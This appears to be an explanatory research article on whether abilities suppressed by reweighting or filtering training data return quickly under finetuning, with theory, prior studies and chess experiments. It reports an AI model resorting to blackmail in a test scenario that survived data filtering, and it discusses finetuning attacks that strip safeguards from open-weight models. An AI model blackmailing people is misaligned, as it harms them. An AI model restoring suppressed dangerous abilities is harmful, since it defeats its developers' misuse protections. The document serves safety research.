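# Does an ability suppressed by reweighting training data return quickly under finetuning on the original data?

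## What the question asks and how relearning speed is measured

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its internal settings, called weights, are random at initialization, before training begins. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the developer runs a large body of text through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch, so that the tokens that actually came next would have received a higher probability. These adjustments reduce the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over many tokens. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.3 nats.

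What a model becomes good at depends on its training distribution, meaning what the text contains and in what proportions. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on chess games in which the side to move is in check on about 7% of boards, so roughly that share of the training goes to escaping check. A developer can change such a share without collecting new data by reweighting, which means multiplying the loss on chosen examples by some factor. A factor of 0.1 makes each chosen example's gradient a tenth as large, and a factor of zero in effect filters the example out. The original distribution is the data in its natural, unbalanced proportions. A rebalanced distribution is the same data with some part made rarer, down-weighted or absent, so that one ability, called the suppressed ability, stays weak.

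Some developers filter training data by removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) also tested filtering individual tokens. One version replaced medical tokens with a placeholder, and another kept them as context but excluded them from the loss. Marosi and Antal likewise kept every input, but included only a fixed fraction *f* (the retained fraction) of a skill's targets in the loss. Keeping the text as context matters because a model that still receives medical words may form a representation of them (a pattern of internal activity that encodes what they are about) even though it isn't trained to produce them.

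Finetuning is further training that starts from the weights of an already trained model instead of from random ones. Here, the starting model has been trained on rebalanced data until it is competent in general but weak at one thing. It is then finetuned on the original distribution. Relearning speed is measured by how much finetuning the model needs before the weak ability reaches the level of a same-size model trained on the original distribution throughout. The obvious comparison is the amount of training an untrained model of the same size needs to reach that level.

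"The same level" needs a definition, because the comparison model could also keep improving. Rathi and Radford counted relearning as complete when the filtered model's loss on medical text matched that of a finished, unfiltered model. Marosi and Antal mostly set a threshold in advance, such as a probability of 0.6 on legal moves when in check, but for a programming language they measured when the model had closed half of its gap in accuracy. Closing half a gap takes less training than closing all of it, so the two kinds of figure aren't directly comparable.

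Differences between probabilities shrink near 0 and 1, so researchers often convert a probability *p* to log odds, or logits: ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). Adding one logit raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.73, or from 0.90 to 0.96. Marosi and Antal also compared models at equal background loss, the prediction error on everything except the withheld ability. Background loss is a gauge of general progress, so they matched it to make sure that a model weak at escaping check hadn't simply trained less.

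### Why developers ask

The main motive is to prevent misuse. Developers would like a model that helps with biology research but does not help anyone build a weapon, an aim Rathi and Radford call capability shaping. Developers usually add safeguards after pretraining, by training the model to refuse certain requests or trying to remove the knowledge behind them. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also change its weights, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Ignorance* that researchers had already undone such safeguards repeatedly, within several hundred finetuning steps. Keeping the dangerous material out of pretraining looks more robust, but how much more depends on how much finetuning it takes to restore the ability.

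A developer may also want two versions of one model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, describes an arrangement in which ordinary users get a model without some dual-use ability, while vetted users get a model with it through a separate, secured service. Fast relearning helps a developer make the stronger version from the weaker one, but it also helps others restore the ability if the weaker version leaks.

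Shah and colleagues also define a "gold standard" for complete suppression, under which restoring an ability to a model should be about as hard as creating it in a model that never developed it. They think partial suppression is useful too, because anything that makes restoration harder reduces risk, particularly for closed models that users can reach only through the developer's service. They call filtering the most intuitive way to suppress an ability, but warn that classifying every piece of training data as harmless or harmful is expensive and will probably be somewhat inaccurate.

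### Never taught, or taught and then trained away

Two models can fail the same test for different reasons. A never-taught model received no training signal for the ability. A once-taught model learned the ability and then lost it, or seemed to, because later training pushed the other way. Using "suppressed" loosely for both cases causes a lot of confusion about relearning speed.

A developer can produce a once-taught model by training on everything and then continuing on narrowed data, or by unlearning, a procedure applied after training to remove an ability or some piece of knowledge. One unlearning method reverses the usual training updates to raise the loss on the unwanted material, and another scrambles the model's internal representations of that material. Some researchers suspect that such methods leave much of the ability in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues open their paper with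 a passage from Jain and colleagues (2023), who argued that finetuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a little more finetuning on a relevant task revives them. A never-taught model has no such ability to revive. It may still learn fast, but only because of what it learned from other data.

Test scores alone are not enough to tell which kind of model one has. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught a small language model invented facts, trained it on a stream of other new facts until it had partly forgotten the first ones, and then retaught them. Reteaching took about 18% fewer updates than teaching invented facts the model had never seen. Since the model had only partly forgotten the facts, some of that saving may reflect knowledge it could still express, although Zhou found faster relearning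 even after adjusting for this.

The never-taught model is also the reference point for the term "unlearning". *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that an unlearned model should be approximately equivalent to one retrained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. If that data contributed to a useful ability, the unlearned model should lose the ability to the extent that the retrained model would lack it. A method designed to keep the ability anyway may be useful, but under this definition it counts as suppression or editing.

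Some real cases fall in between. Filters miss some documents, so a filtered model has often trained on a little of the material. For one of their largest models, Marosi and Antal deliberately left in 3% of the usual share of documents about the programming language Rust. In *DETER* (2026), the developer filters the data but also interrupts pretraining at regular intervals for a few steps that use some of the removed documents to work against the unwanted ability. The model therefore sees the material during pretraining, but is never meant to learn it.

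### What the finetuning data contain

The question concerns finetuning on the original distribution, which contains the missing material in its natural proportion. Many experiments instead finetune on the missing material alone. Rathi and Radford used only medical research papers. O'Brien and colleagues used text related to biological threats, and the test of resistance in *DETER* is finetuning on data from the suppressed domain.

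Finetuning only on the missing domain makes sense for a security test, because an attacker has no reason to spend money training on unrelated text. But it can require far fewer tokens than finetuning on the original mixture. Marosi and Antal label 0.22% of their web text as Rust documents, so finetuning on that mixture takes about 450 million tokens to cover one million tokens of Rust. An attacker who has Rust code needs only the one million. The difference is much smaller for common material. In ordinary chess, for example, about one move in fourteen is a reply to check. Researchers who report relearning speed on the original mixture should therefore state whether they count all the tokens or only those from the missing domain.

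Finetuning on the original mixture and finetuning on the missing material alone may differ in more than density. The original mixture keeps training the model on everything else, so it continues to improve generally, whereas training on a single subject can degrade its other abilities. Results from finetuning on the missing material alone are therefore only indirect evidence on the question.

### Four ways to count

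The simplest unit for measuring relearning speed is the token. Some researchers count training steps instead, but the number of tokens in a step varies. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues ran for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, or about 30,000 tokens per step. A token count measures how much data an attacker needs, but not whether that amount is large for the model in question.

Researchers therefore often divide the number of finetuning tokens by the number of pretraining tokens. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained their models on 550 billion tokens, so those 300 million tokens are 0.055% of pretraining, as Marosi and Antal note. The percentage makes the amount seem small, though 300 million tokens is about the length of a couple of thousand novels.

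Marosi and Antal divide by the amount of training needed to learn the ability from initialization. The result shows how much of that training the model is spared. Psychologists have used almost the same ratio, called savings, since the nineteenth century. In *Memory* (1885), Ebbinghaus considered a poem learned by heart and apparently forgotten half a year later. Relearning it takes noticeably fewer repetitions than learning it the first time, and fewer than a similar new poem would now take. He treated the difference as a measure of what had stayed in memory without being recalled. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, write savings as (*L* − *L*ₜ)/*L*, where *L* is the time to learn something to a set standard and *L*ₜ is the time to relearn it after a delay *t*. When Murre and Dros (2015) repeated his experiment with lists of nonsense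 syllables in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, learning took about 31 repetitions and relearning after twenty minutes took about 16, a saving of 47%. After 31 days the saving was down to 4%. Researchers began studying relearning in neural networks about a century after Ebbinghaus. Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, studied how a network recovers old associations after learning new ones. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, trace the first use of relearning as a measure of a network's forgetting to Hetherington and Seidenberg in 1989. More recently, *Lost but not erased* (2026) counts the training steps that speech models need to regain a set accuracy in a language they have lost.

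Ebbinghaus's comparison with a similar new poem is important because a practised memorizer learns any poem faster than a beginner does. Only the advantage over an equally hard new poem comes from memory of the old one. A model that was never taught the ability is like the practised memorizer with a new poem. Its saving may be large, but it cannot come from memory of the ability. Murre and Chessa also relay a warning that different savings scores can be compared only if learning proceeds at a steady rate. Neural networks seldom learn that way, so a saving measured at one level of ability may not hold at another.

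The last unit is compute, or the money spent on it. For a given model, compute is proportional to tokens, so the relearning share is the same in either unit. Compute per token differs between models, and a model ten times as large needs about ten times as much to train on each token.

How quick relearning appears depends on the measure chosen. Suppose pretraining took 20 billion tokens, an untrained model would need 2 billion of them to reach the required level, and the suppressed ability returns after 20 million. Relearning then takes 0.1% of the tokens used in pretraining and 1% of the tokens an untrained model would need. If pretraining cost a million dollars, relearning costs about a thousand. If the developer instead pretrains on 200 billion tokens and the ability still returns after 20 million, the share of pretraining falls to 0.01%, but an attacker needs as much data as before. A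 share that shrinks as models grow may therefore only reflect the larger amount of pretraining data.

Measured relearning speed can also depend on how training is resumed. When Marosi and Antal resumed training from a saved chess model, they first ran 50 steps without the withheld examples to rebuild the training algorithm's running averages. Without those steps, the ability returned in at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens needed to learn it from initialization. With them, it took 3.1–7.5%.

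Google DeepMind's standard is similarly ambiguous. Shah and colleagues compare restoring an ability with creating it in a model that never developed it, which could be an untrained network or a well-trained one that happened to miss the material. The invented case falls short by a factor of a hundred when compared with the untrained network. If the comparison is with the well-trained one, a model that was never taught the material passes automatically, however fast it learns, because it is the same model it is being compared with. The wording probably fits this second reading better. But Shah and colleagues want the standard to give a strong defence against malicious finetuning, and for that purpose the untrained network is the relevant comparison, since someone who already has the weights only needs to train on the 20 million tokens.

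## What giving data less weight does to a network

Training text mixes many kinds of data, so the loss on the whole is a weighted average of the losses on each kind. Write *π*ₖ for the natural share of kind *k* and *L*ₖ for the model's average loss on it. A developer who multiplies the loss on each kind by a factor *w*ₖ trains the model to minimize

*L* = *w*₁*π*₁*L*₁ + *w*₂*π*₂*L*₂ + *w*₃*π*₃*L*₃ + …

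Every factor is 1 on the original distribution. To suppress an ability, the developer lowers the factor on the data that teach it. The factor *w* and the data's frequency *π* appear in the formula only as the product *wπ*, so in theory a factor of 0.01 has the same effect as making the data a hundred times rarer. Marosi and Antal found the two equivalent in practice in chess experiments.

Giving data less weight can shift the model's predictions by a constant, slow the learning of a skill, or stop the skill from forming at all. How quickly the model relearns depends heavily on which of these happens, because undoing a constant shift takes almost no training, while building a missing skill may take nearly as much as it would have in the first place.

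### A shift that a constant undoes

Suppose a sentence could continue in British or American spelling, and nothing so far reveals which. In the original data, 30% of such sentences turn out British. The model's average loss is −(0.3 ln *p* + 0.7 ln(1−*p*)), where *p* is the probability it gives to British spelling, and the best choice is *p* = 0.3. If the developer multiplies the loss on British text by *w*, the first term becomes 0.3*w* ln *p*, and the best odds become

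*p*/(1−*p*) = *w* × 0.3/0.7.

With *w* = 0.01, the odds fall from 0.43 to 0.0043 and the probability from 30% to 0.43%. The log odds fall from −0.85 to −5.45, a shift of ln 0.01, or −4.6. Adding 4.6 back restores the original prediction. If the network computes these odds in one place, finetuning has to change only one number.

By Bayes' rule, the log odds that a text is British are the sum of two terms, one for how common British text is and one for how strongly the earlier words point to it. The factor *w* changes only the first term, so it lowers the log odds by 4.6 whatever the earlier words are. This drop has little effect on the prediction when those words strongly favour British. If they alone favour it by a million to one, the odds fall from about 430,000:1 to 4,300:1, and the predicted probability stays above 99.9%.

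Relearning should be very fast in this case. When finetuning on the original data begins, the average gradient on the log odds is about 0.3, and every ambiguous sentence contributes to it. The shift that finetuning must reverse also grows only logarithmically as *w* shrinks, so *w* = 0.0001 gives a shift of −9.2, only twice the shift at *w* = 0.01. At *w* = 0 the formula gives minus infinity, but training never reaches it, because the gradient that lowers a probability is proportional to the probability itself and shrinks with it. Under plain gradient descent, a hundred times more training lowers the log odds by only about another 4.6.

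OpenAI ran into a shift of this kind in 2022, after it filtered violent and sexual images out of the training data for its image generator DALL·E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that when asked for "a ceo", a model trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women, but a model trained on the filtered data drew almost only men. The post illustrates the remedy with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining images are cats. Doubling the loss on every dog has the same effect as showing each dog twice, and restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained a classifier to predict whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set and used the resulting odds as the weight, so an image with an 80% chance of being from the unfiltered set got a weight of 4.

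When OpenAI finetuned a filtered model with these weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where they had differed. The post doesn't give the length of the finetuning, so the result shows the correction but not its speed. The filter had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%, an average shift of only 0.09 in log odds. That is far too small to turn a majority of men into almost only men, so either the filter removed many more women from pictures of executives in particular, or something besides the changed proportions contributed. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that the company made the filters less selective for the next version, which also reduced the bias.

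### Slower learning of the same thing

Many abilities are needed only in contexts that the network can recognize from its input. For example, a chess position shows whether the side to move is in check, and Rust code is easy to tell from other text. The best prediction in such a context depends only on data of that kind, so a network with enough capacity can minimize every *L*ₖ at once. Changing the factors doesn't move this minimum as long as they all stay positive. Lowering a factor only shrinks the gradient that leads there.

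Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this on classifiers. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, with factors that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the factors strongly affected how many images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most ratios. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random initialization. (The first figure has a slight advantage, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine initializations before comparing weights.)

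They had expected something like this because of a theorem about linear classifiers. If a straight line can separate two classes, long training moves the boundary towards the line with the widest margin on both sides. That line depends on where the examples lie, not on how much each one counts. However, an L2 penalty, which keeps the network's weights small, restored some of the influence of the loss factors, as did batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. Dropout, which switches off random units, did not.

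Removing examples had a lasting effect, but down-weighting them did not. Networks trained on fewer cats continued to label more images as dogs, and down-weighting the dogs by the same factor failed to correct this. Repetition probably explains why this result seems to contradict the equivalence in chess. Over 1,000 passes, a network eventually fits even a down-weighted photograph, but it can't learn from a deleted one. When a model trains on a huge dataset about once, it fits few examples individually, and halving their number reduces learning about as much as halving their weight.

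Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explained why the effect fades once a network can separate its training data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the photograph experiment and again found an early effect that wore off. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites earlier findings that weighting affects larger models less than smaller ones, but studies models with too few parameters to fit the training data, where the choice of weights still matters.

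*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) derives how much a lower weight slows learning in a simplified two-layer network. The time to learn a feature is proportional to 1/(*λσ*), where *σ* is the feature's strength in the data and *λ* is its effective weight in the loss. The network reaches the same end state with or without the weights. The paper reports the same order of events in a real network that learned four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Under the ordinary loss, the network told the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With higher weights on the rare digits, it was improving on all four by step 70.

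Developers usually stop training language models long before the effect of the weights has faded. Byrd and Lipton also finetuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases. Developers typically finetune it for three or four passes over the data, but with extreme weights the results took more than 100 passes to settle. Pretraining often makes only about one pass over most of the text, so an ability with a low weight may still be weak at the end because learning is unfinished. The weights will also keep shifting predictions in ambiguous contexts, because a model that reads a sentence only once can't memorize which spelling comes next. Byrd and Lipton found that the weights lost their influence even after they had flipped 5% of the labels at random, but their network could memorize each wrong label over many passes.

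If giving data less weight only slows learning, the speed of relearning depends on how much the model still has to learn. Suppose a developer trains on a billion tokens of some programming language with a factor of 0.01, and learning speed is proportional to the factor. The model then gets about as far as it would on 10 million tokens at full weight. If the language takes only 5 million tokens to learn, the suppression has failed and there is nothing to relearn. If it takes 500 million, finetuning at full weight has to make up for the other 490 million, minus whatever the model has learned from other data. Slow learning by itself is therefore no reason to expect fast relearning. If an ability that takes this much data does return quickly, the model must have learned most of what it needs from other training data.

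### Shares too small to learn from

The claim that any positive factor leads to the same solution depends on the network having enough capacity to fit all the data. Real language models don't have enough, so they may not learn an ability whose data falls below a certain share of the training weight.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, in varied wording. They trained a model with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, with 320,000 biographies making up a fraction *r* of the text. The model could recall almost nothing from the biographies up to *r* = 0.25, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above *r* = 0.3. The accuracy of a larger model trained on 1.28 million biographies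 rose from near zero at *r* = 0.3 to 80% at *r* = 0.4.

Gu and colleagues extended the small model's run at *r* = 0.2 to 512 billion tokens, so that each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy still stayed near zero. At high shares, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to 1/*r*, as the slow-learning account predicts. Below about *r* = 0.4 it grew much faster, and at *r* = 0.25 the model needed more than twice as many steps as predicted by even an exponential curve fitted to the higher shares.

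Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem. A model of limited capacity lowers its total loss most by using that capacity where it reduces loss the most. Learning a rare fact reduces loss very little, so general patterns in web text take the space. Learning therefore depends on how often each single fact appears, and a share of 0.3 spread over 320,000 people leaves only about one-millionth of the text for each. This explanation predicts that discarding some of the biographies should help, and it did. At shares where a 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of the 1.28 million biographies, keeping a random half of them, each shown twice as often, raised its accuracy over the whole set to 37%. Keeping 62.5% brought accuracy back to near zero. In a separate experiment with biographies of varying frequency, the minimum frequency needed to learn a fact fell roughly as the 1.15th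 power of model size, so a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer.

Random facts are an extreme case because no other text helps a model guess where an invented person was born. But Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds when the rare material taught a small procedure for calculating the slope of a line between two points.

Interference offers another explanation. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple network that learns many tasks through a shared layer of limited width. It proves that the best network of width *N* keeps the *N* features with the highest utility, defined as a task's frequency times the feature's strength. Frequency enters the loss just as a weight factor would, so lowering a task's weight moves its feature down the ranking until the network drops it. If the network briefly learns such a feature,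 updates from common tasks soon overwrite it.

They then looked for this in language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters by inserting examples of artificial tasks into ordinary pretraining text. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. After each batch with examples of a task, a small model improved a little, then lost the gain before the next such batch. In one measurement, updates from ordinary text overlapped noticeably, though noisily, with the direction of the task in a 20-million-parameter model, and hardly at all in a billion-parameter model. Spacing the examples further apart also made learning worse, even when their overall frequency stayed the same.

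If an ability's share of the training data was below the threshold, the model has learned little of it to build on, so relearning should take about as much training as teaching a competent model something new. The ability's share of the finetuning data also matters, not just the number of tokens. If its natural share is above the threshold, finetuning on the original distribution will eventually restore it. If even the natural share is below the threshold, a model trained on the original distribution lacks the ability too, so there is no original level to recover. Finetuning on the missing material alone raises its share to nearly 100%, which is above the threshold. A model that failed to learn something in pretraining may therefore still be able to learn it. Huang and colleagues chose tasks that every network in their simple setting could learn on its own.

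### When the weight is zero

With a factor of zero, training doesn't directly constrain what the model does in the withheld contexts, so its behaviour there depends on what it learned from everything else. The result may not be the full model with one piece missing.

*Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, November 2026) proves that deleting an arbitrarily small share of the data can make a retrained network learn a feature that the full-data network lacks. In the paper's construction, every input contains a pair of values and a shortcut, which is a number whose sign always matches the label. In most of the data, the sign of the pair's product also matches the label. In the small part to be deleted, the product's sign is always the opposite of the label, and the pair is scaled up (about tenfold if this part is 1% of the data) so that the two groups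 cancel exactly. A small network trained on all the data uses only the shortcut, and the product feature stays at zero throughout training. When a network is retrained without the small part, it learns the product feature, and the shortcut becomes negligible in comparison.

The exact cancellation is artificial, and the network has only a handful of parameters. But Dolgova and colleagues saw a milder version in an image classifier retrained without 20 of its 100 classes. Compared with the full-data network, the retrained one had lost some features and gained others in roughly equal measure. It remained just as useful in general. With a new output layer trained to recognize flowers, it reached 90.3% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for the full-data network.

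The theorem concerns deleting data, whereas finetuning a filtered model on the original distribution adds data back. It still gives a reason for caution, because a filtered model may have to change features it already uses as well as add the missing ones. In a related result, Dolgova and colleagues showed that such changes can be slow. Starting from the full-data network, gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the deleted examples, can take almost as long as retraining from scratch to reach the retrained network's balance of features.

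Filtering can also fail because the remaining data still teach the unwanted behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported such a failure in supervised finetuning (SFT) in June 2026. In SFT, which follows pretraining, a model learns from example responses, often written by another "teacher" model. The team had found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits came from pretraining and SFT together, not from later reinforcement learning (*SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*), so it tried filtering the SFT data. This often had very little effect.

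Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traces two of these traits to their source. The first is refusing to believe that the year is 2026, and the second is resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The team finetuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo, an open model. Both traits appeared when a stronger Gemini model had written the responses, but not when the responses came from Olmo's own training data. Using Olmo's responses for the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date, and Gemini's for the rest, removed the doubts about the year. Dropping those 734 prompts had almost no effect. The results for blackmail were similar when the team did the same with 540 prompts where a response involved roleplay.

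The team considered seven explanations:

- The filter misses mild examples of the trait, and the model generalizes from them.
- Responses carry hidden traces of the teacher model that transfer its traits even when the content is unrelated, an effect known as subliminal learning.
- The model learned a "Gemini" character in pretraining, and SFT data that identify it as Gemini bring the whole character out.
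- The model infers from the remaining responses what kind of assistant would write them, and that assistant also has the trait.
- The SFT prompts leave the behaviour open, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.
- Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the responses are.
- Pretraining has fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data would remove it.

Changing the responses affected these two traits, which is evidence against the last three explanations. Subliminal learning is also unlikely, because it is known to work between models with the same initialization, and here the teacher and student had different ones. The team couldn't tell whether mild examples or an inferred character explained the traits.

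Dropping a prompt sets its weight in the loss to zero and leaves the model free to generalize from the remaining data, while replacing the response trains the model on a target that contradicts the trait. The experiment shows that giving the obvious examples zero weight doesn't guarantee suppression. But the traits were tendencies of a model that could already write and roleplay, so the experiment doesn't show that filtering pretraining data will fail to keep a model from learning a skill. A test of relearning speed means little unless the ability is weak before relearning starts.

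### A bound on relearning time

For simple loss functions, theory puts an upper limit on how long relearning takes. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, take the model's excess loss on the forgotten data, meaning the amount by which it exceeds the lowest achievable loss, and add it up over the whole course of relearning. Under gradient descent the total is at most

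*κ* × (*L*₀ − *L*\*),

where *L*₀ is the loss at the start and *L*\* is the lowest achievable loss. The condition number *κ* is the curvature of the loss in its most curved direction divided by the curvature in its flattest. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the most curved direction, so a large *κ* means slow progress along the flattest.

In the textbook argument for such bounds, each step removes at least a fraction 1/*κ* of the excess loss, so at most (1 − 1/*κ*)ᵗ of it remains after *t* steps. The excess summed over all steps is therefore at most *κ* times the starting excess. By the same argument, reaching an excess of *ε* takes at most *κ* ln((*L*₀ − *L*\*)/*ε*) steps. Going from 2 nats of excess to 0.02 takes at most about 46 steps if *κ* is 10, and about 46,000 if *κ* is 10,000.

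Starting loss alone is thus a poor guide to relearning speed, because two models that are equally bad at something can differ a thousandfold in the limit on their relearning time. A constant shift in log odds can cause a high loss, but finetuning can often correct it quickly through a single bias, which tends to lie in a direction of strong curvature because it affects every ambiguous example at once. Missing features are more likely to involve flat directions, where early changes barely affect the loss.

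The limit depends on assumptions that don't hold for real networks. It requires a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, but the loss of a deep network has many valleys and many directions that are completely flat or curve downwards. In a flat direction *κ* is infinite, so the limit rules nothing out. Tran and Woo also assume that training always ends at the same best solution and that *κ* only falls along the way. Even where these assumptions hold, an upper limit doesn't guarantee that relearning will be slow, which is the guarantee a defender would want.

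Tran and Woo designed an unlearning method to increase both terms in the bound. It raises the loss on the forgotten data and adds noise to the weights. In image classifiers relearning by gradient descent, the noisy versions showed long delays. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, they had to use Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and is also standard for language models. In this experiment, the changes meant to delay relearning made it slightly faster. Adding both to one existing unlearning method lowered the summed excess loss from 538 to 517, and adding them to another lowered it from 530 to 507.

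## Chess models trained with few or no examples of escaping check

Chess is well suited to measuring these effects on a real skill because its rules are exact and a program can check every move a model proposes. *Chess models* here are language models that read games as lists of moves. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) showed that, with enough games to train on, such a model learns where the pieces are and which moves are legal without being given the rules.

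A king is in check when an enemy piece attacks it. The player must then move the king to safety, capture the attacker or put a piece in the way. The laws of chess published by FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, include this duty in a wider rule that no player may make a move that exposes their own king to attack or leaves it under attack. Even a player who is never in check has to obey the ban on exposing the king.

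### Taking the replies out of the loss

Marosi and Antal trained their models on 2024 games from the chess server Lichess between players rated at least 1,500. Each move is one token. To suppress the skill of escaping check, they used a method they call target thinning, which computes the loss on only a fraction *f* of the replies to check but leaves every move in the text. With *f* = 0.1, a model still receives every reply to check as input and uses it to follow the rest of the game, but only one reply in ten trains it to produce such a move.

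A model can learn a lot from tokens it never has to predict. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, replaced about 10% of the tokens in a model's training text with wrong ones. The model became worse at predicting clean text even when the wrong tokens appeared only as context. When the wrong tokens were plausible words, excluding them from the loss did not reduce the damage.

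Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used the same effect in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued pretraining a one-billion-parameter model on text that included toxic Reddit posts, with the loss on the toxic sentences set to zero. Compared with a model trained on the posts in the ordinary way, its internal activity separated toxic from harmless comments better, and its own text was less toxic. A thinned chess model might likewise learn how players answer a check just from having their replies in its input, so Marosi and Antal also trained models on games in which no check occurs.

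Competence at escaping check, written *q*, is the probability the model puts on legal replies divided by the total probability it puts on legal replies and king-unsafe moves. A king-unsafe move is one the piece could otherwise make but which leaves the king under attack. Moves that no piece on the board could make are excluded, so a model that puts 60% on legal replies, 20% on king-unsafe moves and 20% on these impossible moves has a *q* of 0.75. Background loss is the model's loss on held-out positions where the king is not in check.

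Comparing models at equal background loss only makes sense if that loss measures a model's general progress. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that pretraining loss predicts performance on many tasks regardless of model size. But *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reported that models with the same architecture and loss can still perform differently on later tasks. Marosi and Antal therefore tested whether background loss predicts competence at the skills they studied. They fitted curves of competence against background loss to some of their fully taught models, then used the curves to predict competence in 98 other runs across 21 skills. The median error was 0.031 log odds and stayed within 0.16 for every run with at least 100 million parameters, so background loss works well as a measure of progress here.

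### How long the skill is delayed

Models with 9.7 million parameters that were trained on only 10% of the replies to check reached a competence of 0.70 only when their background loss was 0.40 nats lower than that of fully taught models at the same competence. A drop of 0.40 nats means that the probability a model gives to the correct move rises by a factor of about 1.5 on (geometric) average across positions unrelated to check.

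Dropping the same number of randomly chosen targets caused no delay, so the delay came from losing the replies to check, not from less training overall. Giving every reply a weight of 0.1 had the same effect as keeping 10% of them at full weight. At equal background loss, the two kinds of model differed by only 0.009 log odds.

That match was not guaranteed. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) explains why changing how often examples appear can work better than changing their weights, even though the two are statistically equivalent. The paper is about correcting a biased sample, which usually means multiplying the loss on rare examples by a large factor. A factor of 0.1 makes gradients smaller, which is probably less disruptive. Marosi and Antal compared the two methods only at this factor and for this skill.

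The delay grows slowly at first as the developer removes more replies, so removing half of the examples of a skill adds little delay. Marosi and Antal fitted the curve 0.77 × (1 − *f*^0.28) nats to 50 thinned runs, where *f* is the fraction of replies kept. It gives a delay of 0.14 nats for keeping half of the replies and 0.37 nats for keeping a tenth. The curve doesn't exactly reproduce the 0.40 because they fitted it at a competence of 0.75 and across all sizes.

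Model size hardly affected the delay. In models from 9.7 million to 3.0 billion parameters, keeping 10% of the replies delayed the skill by 0.29 to 0.49 nats, and a tenfold increase in size changed the delay by at most 0.03 nats. At a lower competence of 0.659, the delay grew by 0.04 to 0.06 nats for each tenfold increase in size. But the fully taught models' curves are nearly flat at that level, so a tiny difference in competence shifts the measured starting point a lot.

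The same delay in nats can hold a skill back for much longer if it falls late in training, because loss falls ever more slowly. One 64-million-parameter chess model's loss fell from 2.21 to 1.88 nats over about 96 million tokens, then took another 451 million to reach 1.62.

Marosi and Antal also filtered out whole games containing a check until only 10% or 3% of the usual share of replies to check remained. The resulting delays were 87% and 78% as long as those from thinning to the same shares. Clearly, the thinned models got no head start over the filtered ones from reading the unscored replies.

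### Deriving the gap from two other models

Marosi and Antal derive the effect of thinning from a simplified account of how a network predicts moves. In this account, the network's representation groups a position with many training positions, and the network predicts moves according to their weighted frequency in that group. Replies to check count with weight *f*, and moves from ordinary positions count with total weight *r*.

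No reply to check in the training games leaves the king under attack, because that would be illegal. On the board in question, king-unsafe moves therefore get all their probability from the ordinary positions. Let *a* be the share of the replies to check that would be legal on this board, *b* the share of the ordinary moves that would be legal, and *c* the share of the ordinary moves that would be king-unsafe. The odds of a legal move against a king-unsafe one are then

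(*fa* + *rb*) / (*rc*).

Only the top line contains *f*, and it rises in a straight line. So if one knows the odds for a fully taught model (*f* = 1) and a never-taught model (*f* = 0) with the same background loss, one also knows them for every fraction in between:

odds(*f*) = *f* × odds(1) + (1 − *f*) × odds(0).

For example, if the fully taught model gives odds of 20:1 (95%) and the never-taught model gives 1:1 (50%), a model trained with a tenth of the replies should give 2.9:1 (74%).

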